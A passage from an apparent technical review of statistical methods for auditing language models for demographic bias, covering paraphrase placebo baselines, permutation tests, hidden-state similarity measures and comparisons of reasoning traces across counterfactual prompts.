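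The size of the placebo edit affects the comparison. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased a growing share of the tokens in medical cases, from 5% to 60%, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. Almost any target edit would look harmless beside a heavy paraphrase and important beside a light one. To match the sizes, they counted the tokens that the target edit changed and gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed a similar share, within half a percentage point. For one patient described as "28F", the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

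They then compared the two effects case by case. For each prompt, let p be the original, p′ the target edit and p″ the placebo edit. The excess effect is

Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″),

where d measures how far the answer probabilities move. A one-sided paired t-test shows whether the average excess is above zero. Flip rates have no such value for each case, so Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew cases at random with replacement, keeping each original together with both of its edits, and recomputed the difference in flip rates. After 1,000 draws, the p-value is the share in which the difference was zero or negative.

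In one set of simulations, measures based on probabilities were far more sensitive than flip rates, which miss any shift that leaves the answer unchanged. On a question that the model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, two measures of agreement between paired answers detected no simulated effect, however large.

### Results that disappear and one that survives

MedPerturb, a medical benchmark, reported that changes of gender and style influence models more than they influence clinicians. Yang and colleagues reran its triage questions on 100 cases with two Llama models. On each model, they tested four edits (swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language) on three questions with five measures, for a total of 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 effects exceeded the paraphrase baseline, all from colourful language in the smaller model.

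The choice of placebo changed the results for style. Both style edits had many significant effects when the placebo was a fixed sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment". But this short sentence was a poor match for the style edits, which typically rewrote more than half of the text. Five effects remained when the placebo was a paraphrase, though these may be slightly exaggerated because the paraphrases were sometimes much shorter than the style edits. The gender edits were easier to match and had no significant effect against either placebo.

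A second reanalysis used Q-Pain, 50 cases in which a model decides whether to give a patient pain medication. Among eight groups defined by race and gender, 5 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in how often GPT-2 Large would deny treatment. In 4 of those 5 pairs, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This weakens the original conclusion about race, but two significant effects can still differ in size. A separate regression compared race swaps directly with the paraphrases and showed no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients in GPT-2 Large or two Qwen3 models.

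The method can detect bias when there is enough data. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios collection, changed the gender in each, and had a model choose the profession. The gender swap changed Qwen3-32B's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. But changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. This would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% for a borderline biography, but few biographies were near the borderline, so few answers flipped.

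MedPerturb has 100 cases, so an excess of 0.7 percentage points, like the one in Bias-in-Bios, would amount to less than one flipped answer and would probably have gone unnoticed.

Direction mattered as much as sample size. The Bias-in-Bios regression tested whether answers moved consistently against women, whereas flip rates and divergences measure only how much they moved. The same distinction affects another reanalysis, which used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people described by age, race and gender. In Llama-3.1-70B, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.0 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts exceeded the paraphrase baseline in tests that compared only the size of the shifts. On such a test, a paraphrase that moves half the decisions up by one unit and half down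 by one scores the same as a race edit that moves them all up by one unit, although only the race edit favours a group. The null result therefore doesn't show whether the race edit shifted decisions more consistently in one direction than paraphrasing would.

### Repeat runs and names from the same group

A more basic control is to run the same prompt again unchanged. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token, but hosted models can still give different answers to identical prompts. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency department cases on a scale from 1 to 5. They built 9,346 counterfactual pairs by changing the patient's gender and first name while keeping the race that the name suggests. They also ran 500 unchanged cases twice through Gemini-3-Flash at temperature 0. The ratings differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs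 (0.4%), compared with 11.7% for the gender swap.

They did not repeat this control on the other four models, but the study's "blind" condition is a rough substitute. In it, they removed name, age and gender from both prompts and replaced gendered pronouns with "they". The two prompts in a pair should then be identical, so any remaining differences look like run-to-run noise. The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the female version received the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the male version did.

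| Model | Flips, gender and name swapped | Ratio | Flips, details removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation, and they concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. For the last three models in the table, the flip rate alone does not support that conclusion, because pairs without gender information flipped about as often or more often. The comparison is imperfect, since removing details may make cases harder to rate and so increase the noise.

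Most of the changes in DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings went against women. After the gender swap, the female version got the less urgent rating in about 8.2% of pairs and the male version in about 3.8%. With the details removed, the two outcomes were equally common. Noise may explain how many ratings changed, but it doesn't explain this imbalance.

Swapping names within a group is a closer placebo for an edit that changes a name. Young and Matthews replaced names with others of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. In DeepSeek-V3.1, this changed 9.9% of ratings, nearly as many as the full gender swap, but the changes went in both directions about equally (a ratio of 1.02). In Gemini-3-Flash, it changed 18.5%, more than the full swap's 11.7%. The Gemini comparison is unreliable because the name swaps ran through a different hosting service from the main study. All three follow-up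 edits to Gemini's prompts changed between 18% and 19.2% of ratings, which suggests that the change of service caused many of the flips.

At higher temperatures, the model also samples its words at random. Yang and colleagues drew 10 answers per MedPerturb prompt at temperature 0.7, pooled the answers to the original and edited prompts, and shuffled which prompt each answer came from. This permutation test is informative here because it breaks the link between the answers and the edit while keeping the case the same. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a difference larger than sampling noise, but only 2 of those also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. Some of that gap may arise because the two tests use different statistics. Even so, a difference larger than sampling noise shows only that the wording affected the answers in some way.

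In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey as particular employees, and changed the employee's gender. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations of the individual shifts, compared with about 0.09 for repeated runs. Seven models had effects below that repeated-run level. Relative to the variation among real employees, the average shift was only 0.06 standard deviations. An effect can therefore be consistent enough to distinguish from noise and still be small.

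### Objections to placebo baselines

A paraphrase may not be neutral. In a medical case, a small change of wording can alter how severe a symptom sounds or how reliable the patient seems. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it makes their test conservative, because the target edit must have a larger effect than a placebo paraphrase that has some real effect itself. An auditor could therefore hide a bias, deliberately or not, by choosing paraphrases that aren't neutral.

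Two edits can change the same number of tokens but change the meaning by different amounts. For example, swapping "male" for "female" changes the meaning more than swapping "somewhat" for "fairly". This is partly intended, since the audit is meant to detect the difference in meaning. When Yang and colleagues asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of answers in the smaller Llama model and 96% in the larger one, while matched paraphrases flipped almost none. The mismatch is a bigger problem when the target edit conveys more than the attribute. Replacing Emily with Lakisha also introduces a rarer name and perhaps a different social class, which a paraphrase of the loan request does not. A baseline that swaps two names from the same group, matched on frequency and token count, controls for more of these differences.

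An attribute may have an effect even when its flip rate does not clearly exceed the placebo's. In the smaller DeepSeek model, the excess flip rate on MedQA was 0.8 percentage points, with a one-sided p of 0.27. If the bootstrap differences were roughly normal, this implies a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.4. The data are therefore compatible with no effect of gender, with the 1.4-point excess found in the larger model, and with twice that excess. An auditor claiming that an effect is negligible should decide beforehand what size would matter and show that the interval excludes effects that large.

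A model with a large placebo effect, such as one that changes 14% of its diagnoses when someone rewords a sentence, is unreliable for every patient, even if the changes are not evidence of gender bias.

### The same test for hidden states

Yang and colleagues tested only outputs, but the paired test carries over if a distance between hidden states replaces the distance between answers. For application i, let xᵢ be the hidden state with the original name, tᵢ the one after the target edit and bᵢ the one after the placebo edit, all at the same layer and token position. The excess distance is

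Δᵢ = d(xᵢ, tᵢ) − d(xᵢ, bᵢ).

If the target edit replaces Emily with Lakisha, the placebo edit might replace Emily with Emilee, which also has two tokens. Suppose five applications give these distances, as shares of the distance between unrelated prompts:

| Application | Emily to Lakisha | Emily to Emilee | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
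| 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The target edit moves the hidden state by 0.20 on average, and the placebo edit moves it by 0.18. The differences between the two edits across the five applications average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.0187 and a standard error of 0.0187/√5 = 0.0084. The t-statistic is 0.02/0.0084 = 2.4, and the one-sided p-value is 0.04. Without pairing the two edits by application, p would be about 0.33, because some applications are much more sensitive than others to any change of name.

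With so few applications, an exact test is safer. If the target and placebo edits had the same effect, the labels on the two distances in each row would be interchangeable. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or keep the labels, and 2 of them give an average excess of at least 0.02, so p is 2/32, or 0.06.

Subtracting Euclidean distances understates the attribute's effect. Suppose the change of wording moves the hidden state by 3 units and the change of race moves it by 1 unit at right angles. The total distance is √(9 + 1) = 3.16, so the excess over a placebo with the same wording effect is only 0.16. With squared distances, the excess is 10 − 9 = 1, the square of the race effect. Cosine distance is roughly proportional to the square of small movements, so it does not need to be squared.

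Reusing names reduces the effective sample size. In an audit with 1,500 applications and 15 names per group, each name appears about 100 times. If one name is unusual for a reason unrelated to race, it will shift the results for all of its applications, and a t-test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. A simple correction is to average the excess for each name, then test the 15 averages.

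Like flip rates, distances ignore direction. Suppose every placebo edit moves the hidden state by 1 unit in a random direction, and every target edit does the same but adds a shift of 0.3 units in one fixed direction. The average distance rises only from 1 to about 1.04. Over 1,500 edits, however, the mean difference vector has a length of about 1/√1,500 = 0.03 for the placebo edits and 0.30 for the target edits. If the random part depends mostly on the name and there are only 15 names, the placebo length could be as high as 1/√15 = 0.26, and the shift would be hard to distinguish from noise. An auditor should therefore use many names and compare both the distances and the mean difference vectors with those from placebo edits.

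Some studies have made comparisons of this kind. Nayeem and Rafiei compared single-token and multi-token names from the same group to test how a demographically irrelevant name change affects a model's internal states, but they did not use the result as a baseline for race. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study includes a placebo based on names of the same race as part of its experiments on changing hidden states.

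### Reporting the most divergent layer

Running this test at every layer and reporting the largest excess raises the false-positive rate, as does searching for the best-matching layers. With 48 independent layers and no real effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Reporting the largest excess also exaggerates the effect. The largest of 12 independent layers would average about 1.6 standard errors above zero by chance, and the largest of 48 about 2.2, so a deeper model would tend to look more biased.

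The labels "target" and "placebo" should be shuffled, because shuffling the applications would only test whether the pairs are related. The auditor first computes the t-statistic at every layer, which puts the layers on a common scale, and records the largest. They then swap the two labels for a random selection of applications, using the same selection at every layer, and record the largest t-statistic again. After a few hundred repetitions with new random selections, the p-value is the share of all the recorded maxima, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. If several applications share a name, the auditor should swap their labels together.

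A simpler option is to choose the layer using half of the names and measure the excess at that layer using the other half. This reduces statistical power somewhat, but the search for a layer does not inflate the estimated effect.

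## Which measures agree with what models do

A placebo baseline shows whether an edit moves the hidden states unusually far, but not whether the chosen measure responds to the movements that change the model's decisions. Researchers can test this by altering a representation in ways that should or should not affect behaviour and checking whether the score changes accordingly.

### Sensitivity and specificity

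Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed this approach because popular measures gave conflicting answers to basic questions, such as which layers of two networks are most alike. They borrowed two criteria from statistics. A measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

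Ding and colleagues compared CKA with two older methods. One is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sum of one table's coordinates that correlates best with a weighted sum of the other's. It then finds the next-best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, then averages the correlations. They focused on a version called PWCCA, which gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the original table.

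Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one table until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains. For tables X and Y, centred and scaled to the same overall size, the squared distance is

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖², taken over all rotations and reflections R.

It runs from 0 to 2.

One test of specificity compared BERT models that differed only in their random training seed. Such models behave much alike, so their matching layers should be similar. Measured by PWCCA, however, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. CKA did much better, and Procrustes distance fell in between.

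To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, then classified film reviews as positive or negative using what was left. Its accuracy started at 80%, where chance is 50%. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the altered layer and the original exceeded the distance between the original and the same layer of a model trained with a different random seed.

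| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point | Correlation with accuracy, components deleted | Correlation with accuracy, layers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The last two columns give a more formal version of the tests. Ding and colleagues collected many representations and took the one with the highest probe accuracy as a reference. For each of the others, they recorded the difference in accuracy from the reference and the distance to it. They then computed the rank correlation between the accuracy differences and the distances, which is 1 if both put the representations in the same order.

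CKA reacts so late because the largest directions dominate it. If a table varies three times as much along one direction as along another, and an edit deletes the weaker direction, CKA drops from 1 to 0.994 (0.6% of its range), while the squared Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.10 (5% of its range). CCA, by contrast, ignores how much the table varies along each direction, so it can give too much weight to noise in a minor one.

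Another test bears on whether internal differences can reveal behaviour that an auditor has not yet observed. It used 100 BERT models that performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but whose accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on sentences designed to make a common shortcut fail. Distances computed only from the ordinary sentences correlated at 0.46 (CKA) to 0.57 (PWCCA) with the differences in accuracy on the difficult ones. So some of the differences between seeds that PWCCA had detected corresponded to differences in behaviour. But on two other sets of difficult sentences, with models that also differed in their pretraining, no correlation exceeded 0.25.

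Procrustes distance did consistently well, but in a bias audit it misses two changes that CKA also misses. Centring removes a shift that is the same for every applicant, and the best-fitting reflection undoes a reversal of the effect of income. Neither step is necessary when both tables come from the same network. Without them, Procrustes distance is the Euclidean distance between the tables, which detects both changes.

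### Later benchmarks found no overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 network designs and six tests. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for networks that process graphs. Procrustes distance stayed in the top half throughout.

The ranking also depended on whether behaviour meant individual predictions or overall accuracy. Among BERT models trained to classify film reviews, CKA correlated at 0.48 with differences in predictions for individual reviews, but at −0.06 with differences in overall accuracy. For individual predictions, the best neighbourhood-based measure reached 0.56 and PWCCA scored −0.32. Two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, so an auditor should validate a measure against individual decisions rather than approval rates.

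Small choices in preparing the data mattered too. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale the tables to the same size. The version with scaling scored 0.49 at separating BERT models trained on real labels from those trained on random labels, and the version without scaling scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combined several measures into one score, which recovered known groupings of models and brain areas better than any single measure did. The individual scores were still needed to explain which properties made two systems similar. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) proposes new measures and tests them on ReSi, but still describes performance as very task-dependent.

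Probes are an imperfect standard of behaviour because they show what information a new classifier could extract, not what the model uses. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* therefore disables groups of units and tests whether similarity measures track the resulting change in the network's own performance.

Theoretical work also suggests that the geometry of representations alone is not enough to determine what a model does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found that two-layer linear networks with similar representations can compute different functions, and that networks with different representations can compute the same function. However, networks that are robust to noise in their parameters must use task-specific representations.

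*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives that similar representations guarantee similar function on every task, which seems to contradict this. But it defines representational similarity in terms of reconstructing the input, so its result concerns the information that two representations retain. For example, reversing the effect of income loses no information about the applicant but can change the decision.

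Inferring a difference in representation from a difference in behaviour is safer than the reverse, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their earlier survey. If two prompts lead to different decisions, their hidden states must differ somewhere, so a measure that shows no difference at any layer has failed to detect it.

### Four measures and 21 multilingual models

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested four measures of how similarly a model represents a sentence and its translation. They compared each measure with cross-lingual transfer, which is how well a model performs a task in other languages after training on it only in English. A model that represents a sentence and its translation alike should transfer well, so a good measure should predict transfer.

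One study recorded the hidden states of 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, for 1,012 sentences in ten languages. It then trained each model on five tasks in English, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and averaged its scores across up to nine other languages.

*High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) introduced neighbourhood overlap, which measures how thoroughly languages mix. Holmström and colleagues pooled 10,000 tokens from each language and found each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The bridge score B is the share of a language's tokens that have at least three other languages among their neighbours. The reachability score R is the share of the other languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one of that language's tokens.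 The overlap is the harmonic mean of B and R, 2BR/(B + R), averaged over languages.

One token is enough to count a language as reached, so with 10,000 tokens R is probably close to 1 and B determines most of the score. If R is exactly 1, Qwen3-8B's score of 0.63 means about 46% of its tokens had such mixed neighbours, and the score of 0.15 for OPT-6.7B, a model trained mostly on English, means about 8% did.

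Del and Fishel (2022) introduced per-neuron correlation in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*. The measure correlates each hidden-state coordinate's values for a set of sentences with its values for their translations, then averages the absolute correlations over all coordinates. It works only within one network, because a given coordinate must be the same unit in both runs.

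The mixture-model score projects the hidden states onto the principal components that explain 98% of the variance. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's tokens and computes the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. The fourth measure is ordinary CKA on averaged sentence vectors.

| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | p within families | Correlation without OPT |
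|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood overlap | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 | 0.78 |
| Per-neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Mixture-model score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The within-family test shuffles the transfer scores among models of the same family, which leaves differences between families intact. Only neighbourhood overlap passed this test, so it is the only measure that passed every control.

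CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all 21 models, so it hardly distinguished them. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the direction that all hidden states share, but their formula centres each table, which removes any shared vector. A more likely cause is that a few directions dominate, at least in the models where two components hold nearly all the variance.

Del and Fishel had already found a case in which CKA missed a similarity. They trained three versions of a multilingual model that normalised their layers differently, and all three transferred equally well from English to French. In one, CKA between languages was close to zero from the middle layer onwards. Yet in those layers, an English sentence's nearest neighbour among 10,000 French sentences was its translation more than half the time.

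CKA did poorly here but ranked first for language models in ReSi. The two results are compatible because ReSi compares different models on the same text, while Holmström and colleagues compare one model's states for different texts, which is closer to a bias audit.

### Language identity in the discarded directions

In every model with a high mixture-model score, the projection kept only two components out of 1,024 or more. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language, some on the kept components and others on the discarded ones. At the layers with high scores, accuracy was around the 10% expected by chance on the two kept components, and 96–99% on the rest. The projection had discarded the information that separated the languages, which made it look as if the models had merged them.

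The score also failed in the other direction, with a low value for a model that transferred well. The XGLM models spread their variance over hundreds or thousands of components, and XGLM-4.5B scored 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B. But XGLM-4.5B's transfer score was 0.55, closer to BLOOM-7.1B's 0.60 than to OPT-6.7B's 0.41.

The same loss could hide the effect of a name. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 10,000 across mortgage applications, and 100 others each have a variance of 1. The first two account for 99.5% of the variance. If changing Emily to Lakisha moves one of the others by three standard deviations, a projection that keeps 98% of the variance removes the change. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes another common measure, SVCCA, that also keeps only the top components before comparing. Two-dimensional plots of hidden states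 based on principal components could hide the change for the same reason.

An auditor who projects hidden states should therefore also measure the difference in the part that the projection discards. However, a probe's success on that part shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### What the controls leave open

Size and family were controlled for separately, which matters because larger models tend to score higher on both overlap and transfer. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, neighbourhood overlap ranks the models in the same order as parameter count, so within those families it predicts transfer no better than size does. The two orders differ only in XGLM, where the published scores give a correlation with transfer of 0.90 for parameter count and −0.10 for neighbourhood overlap. These figures are imprecise because each family has only five models, but the within-family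 test cannot separate overlap from size.

Comparing languages within each model avoids this problem. Holmström and colleagues tested whether languages with higher similarity scores also had better transfer. The median correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.77 with per-neuron correlation with English as the similarity measure, 0.68 with neighbourhood overlap and 0.47 with CKA with English. An audit that compares several edits in one model is more like this analysis than like a ranking of 21 models. On that evidence, per-neuron correlation is at least as good a candidate as neighbourhood overlap.

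Neighbourhood overlap may also have an advantage because it resembles the outcome. It measures how much languages mix locally in the hidden states, and transfer depends on that mixing. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the mixture-model score also resembles the outcome and did much worse. Their reply is only partly convincing, because they also show that the mixture-model score failed for a separate reason, the projection. They recommend neighbourhood overlap as the measure that withstood their controls, but do not call it validated.

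Their study has an advantage over some others because none of the four measures was their own. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), for example, also compared measures against cross-lingual transfer and found that its own new measure did best.

The step from translations to names is large, because a translation changes nearly every token, while a name swap changes one word and leaves most scores close to their maximum. An auditor would also need to change per-neuron correlation before using it, because taking absolute values hides a reversal of the effect of income, as CKA does. Del and Fishel justify the absolute values by noting that the next layer can flip a sign with a negative weight, but both prompts pass through the same weights in that layer. Wilie and colleagues give the formula without absolute values, and that version would reveal the reversal. Neither version detects a constant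 shift, because correlation does not depend on averages.

### Neighbours in a counterfactual pair

Neighbourhood overlap is almost useless in its original form, because the nearest neighbour of Emily's application is usually Lakisha's otherwise identical one. With two groups of names, the auditor would have to lower the threshold from three other groups to one. Nearly every prompt would then pass because of its own counterpart, and the score would be close to 1 however the model treated the names.

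Suppose the applications lie 10 units apart on a line, and changing the name moves each one v units along it. Each application's renamed counterpart remains its nearest neighbour as long as v is below 5, so shifts of 0.1 and 4.9 get the same score, even if the larger one turns many approvals into denials.

Excluding the counterpart doesn't solve the problem. If Emily's next-nearest application is a request for $310,000, both versions of that request lie at almost the same distance from hers. A tiny difference determines which is closer, so the result with a single neighbour could range from complete mixing to complete separation without any meaningful change in the model. The auditor could instead keep only one randomly chosen version of each application, but the effect of the name would then be harder to distinguish from other differences between applications, and the audit would lose the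 precision that pairing provides.

A better design holds the application fixed and varies only the name. With 15 White-associated and 15 Black-associated names, each version of the application has 29 possible nearest neighbours, 14 of them from its own group. If race played no part, about 48% of nearest neighbours would come from the same group. A much higher share would mean the model groups the names by race or by something correlated with it, such as frequency or token count. Swaps within a group serve as the placebo edits. The share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the auditor should report it alongside a distance.

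Other neighbourhood measures, including the one that did best on BERT's predictions, find neighbours within each table separately and then compare them. This avoids the problem with counterparts, but if the measure uses Euclidean distance, a constant shift between the tables doesn't change any neighbours, so the score stays at 1.

None of these benchmarks used demographic edits, but an auditor can run Ding and colleagues' test on the model under audit. The auditor takes a few hundred applications and makes edits of known relevance, such as lowering the income, improving the credit score or rewording a sentence. For each edit, they record the internal distance and the change in the model's approval margin, then compute the rank correlation between the two for each measure and layer. Large changes in income could produce a high correlation by themselves, so the correlation should also be high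 among the small edits, which are closer in size to a change of name. The auditor should choose the measure before looking at any results for names.

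## Comparing written reasoning across counterfactual prompts

A model given Emily's mortgage application twice will usually write two different reasoning traces, because it picks its words partly at random. A difference between one trace for Emily and one for Lakisha is therefore not evidence that the name had an effect. The auditor needs to know whether traces for different names differ more than traces for the same name.

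At temperature 0, each prompt gives essentially one trace, but a tiny change of wording can still change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts may diverge from there. With only one trace per prompt, the auditor cannot tell whether a difference comes from the name specifically or from editing the prompt at all.

### Distances within and between prompts

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, recommend sampling many responses to each prompt and comparing the two collections. For the mortgage audit, a version of their design has four steps:

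1. Sample 20 traces for each prompt.
2. Replace names and pronouns in the traces with neutral placeholders, so that the name itself does not count as a difference in reasoning.
3. Measure the distance between every two of the 40 traces. This gives 190 distances between Emily traces, 190 between Lakisha traces and 400 between an Emily trace and a Lakisha trace.
4. Average each of these three groups of distances.

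Suppose the averages are 0.40 within Emily's traces, 0.42 within Lakisha's and 0.43 between the two. The excess is twice the between-prompt distance minus both within-prompt distances:

2 × 0.43 − 0.40 − 0.42 = 0.04.

Comparing only traces for different names would give a distance of 0.43, although traces for the same name are almost as far apart. If the name had no effect, the three averages would differ only by chance, and the excess would be about zero. The within-prompt averages must leave out the distance from each trace to itself, which is always zero. Including those zeros would lower the two averages to 0.38 and 0.399 and double the excess to 0.08.

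To test whether 0.04 could be chance, the auditor pools the 40 traces, randomly labels 20 of them "Emily" and the rest "Lakisha", and recalculates the excess. If 23 of 1,000 shuffles give at least 0.04, the p-value is 24/1,001, or 0.024. Rauba and colleagues stress that the shuffle must move whole responses and not individual scores. The 780 distances come from only 40 traces, so one odd trace affects 39 of them, and a test that treated them as independent would give p-values that are far too small.

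Statisticians call the excess an energy distance. If the traces are unit-length vectors and the distance is cosine distance, the excess equals the squared distance between the two average vectors, so it misses differences that cancel in the average, as in the earlier example of token vectors. Euclidean distance avoids this because the excess is then zero only if the two distributions are the same.

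Testing one application shows only how the model treats that one, so the auditor repeats the procedure for many applications, shuffles labels only within each, and averages the excesses. A statistically significant result is still not enough, because standard tests on sampled responses can reject the null hypothesis for rewordings that a user considers irrelevant. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) points out this problem and widens the null hypothesis to include such rewordings. An auditor can similarly compare the excess with the one a paraphrase produces, as Yang and colleagues did for answers.

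### What the measures confuse with reasoning

The design works with any distance between texts, but each common choice also responds to things other than the reasoning:

| Measure | What it compares | What else can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Shared words and phrases | Synonyms, word order, length |
| Embedding similarity | One vector for each trace | Topic, tone, length |
| Coded reasoning steps | The type, content or order of steps | How finely the model divides its steps |
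| Judgement by another model | An overall rating | Fluency, length, the judge's instructions |
| Answers after cutting the trace short | The probability of each answer at that point | How early the decisive step comes, how the prompt demands an answer |

Word overlap treats "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as different, although they make the same recommendation. It also scores "approve the loan" and "do not approve the loan" as similar. An embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, handles the first case better. But its similarity scores rise with text length (see the section on token positions), and some embedding models process only the start of a long text.

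Rauba and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters. They put one of eight role instructions before a healthcare question, four medical (such as "Act as a doctor") and four not (such as "Act as a comedian"), and checked whether the responses changed. Three roles had a significant effect when they used one embedding model, and all eight did with each of three others. With word-overlap scores, the number of significant roles was between one and five. It ranged from two to eight depending on the formula used to compare the collections of responses, and the formulas that gave eight were all energy distances.

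The ranking of the roles was more stable than their statistical significance, and the child and the comedian usually ranked near the top. By one energy distance, "Act as a doctor" scored 0.01 and "Act as a child" scored 0.14, and both were highly significant. An auditor would learn more from comparing each effect's size with that of a placebo edit than from either p-value. Zero is not a useful baseline for the paper's main effect size, since "Act as a doctor" scored 0.22 for GPT-4 without being significant.

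Long prompts can also hide an effect. Once the prompts reached 800 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect, so a null result for a name in a long application may only mean the auditor sampled too few traces.

### Scores against human judges

The best test of a trace measure is whether people who read the traces agree with it. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, made this comparison for traces in different languages. They gave six models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. They kept only pairs in which both traces reached the correct answer and a model acting as judge accepted both as valid.

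They scored each pair in three ways. The whole-answer score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two complete responses. For the structural score, they split the responses into steps and the steps into sentences. They rescaled the sentence similarities for each pair of languages, so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and close translations about 1. They then matched each sentence with its most similar counterpart, combined these matches into a similarity for every pair of steps, and matched each step with its best counterpart. The order score measures whether matched steps come in the same sequence.

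Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the average whole-answer score ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, the average structural score from 0.50 to 0.63, and the average order score from 0.31 to 0.47. The scores use different scales and embedding models, so their values are not directly comparable, and comparing ranks is safer. The whole-answer and structural ranks agree only weakly. Among the quarter of pairs with the highest whole-answer similarity, 52% to 67% were outside the top quarter for structure, compared with the 75% expected if the two scores were unrelated.

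Bilingual annotators then rated how equivalent the reasoning was in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs from Claude Opus 4.6, without seeing the scores:

| Correlation with human ratings | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Structural score | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Order score | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Whole-answer score | −0.07 | 0.03 |

The structural score matched the annotators' ratings significantly better than the whole-answer score did in both studies (p = 0.007). A language model that judged the same pairs agreed with the annotators less closely than the structural score did, and it never used the label "substantially different". The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how high any correlation with their ratings could be. Still, a correlation of about 0.4 leaves most of the variation in those ratings unexplained, so the structural score is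 a poor substitute for reading the traces.

Sun and colleagues also paraphrased 337 questions in English as a placebo edit, to test whether changing the language matters more than changing the wording. For 272 of them, two English traces were more similar in structure than an English trace and its counterparts in other languages, by 0.09 on average. However, they generated all the traces at temperature 0 and never resampled an identical prompt, so the study does not show how much of the remaining difference is ordinary variation.

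The study kept only pairs with the same correct answer, which makes sense for comparing explanations. A bias audit would need to keep the other pairs too, because they include the applications on which the name changed the decision. Harder problems in the study produced less similar traces, so an auditor should compare the target and placebo edits on the same applications.

### Reusing the same random noise

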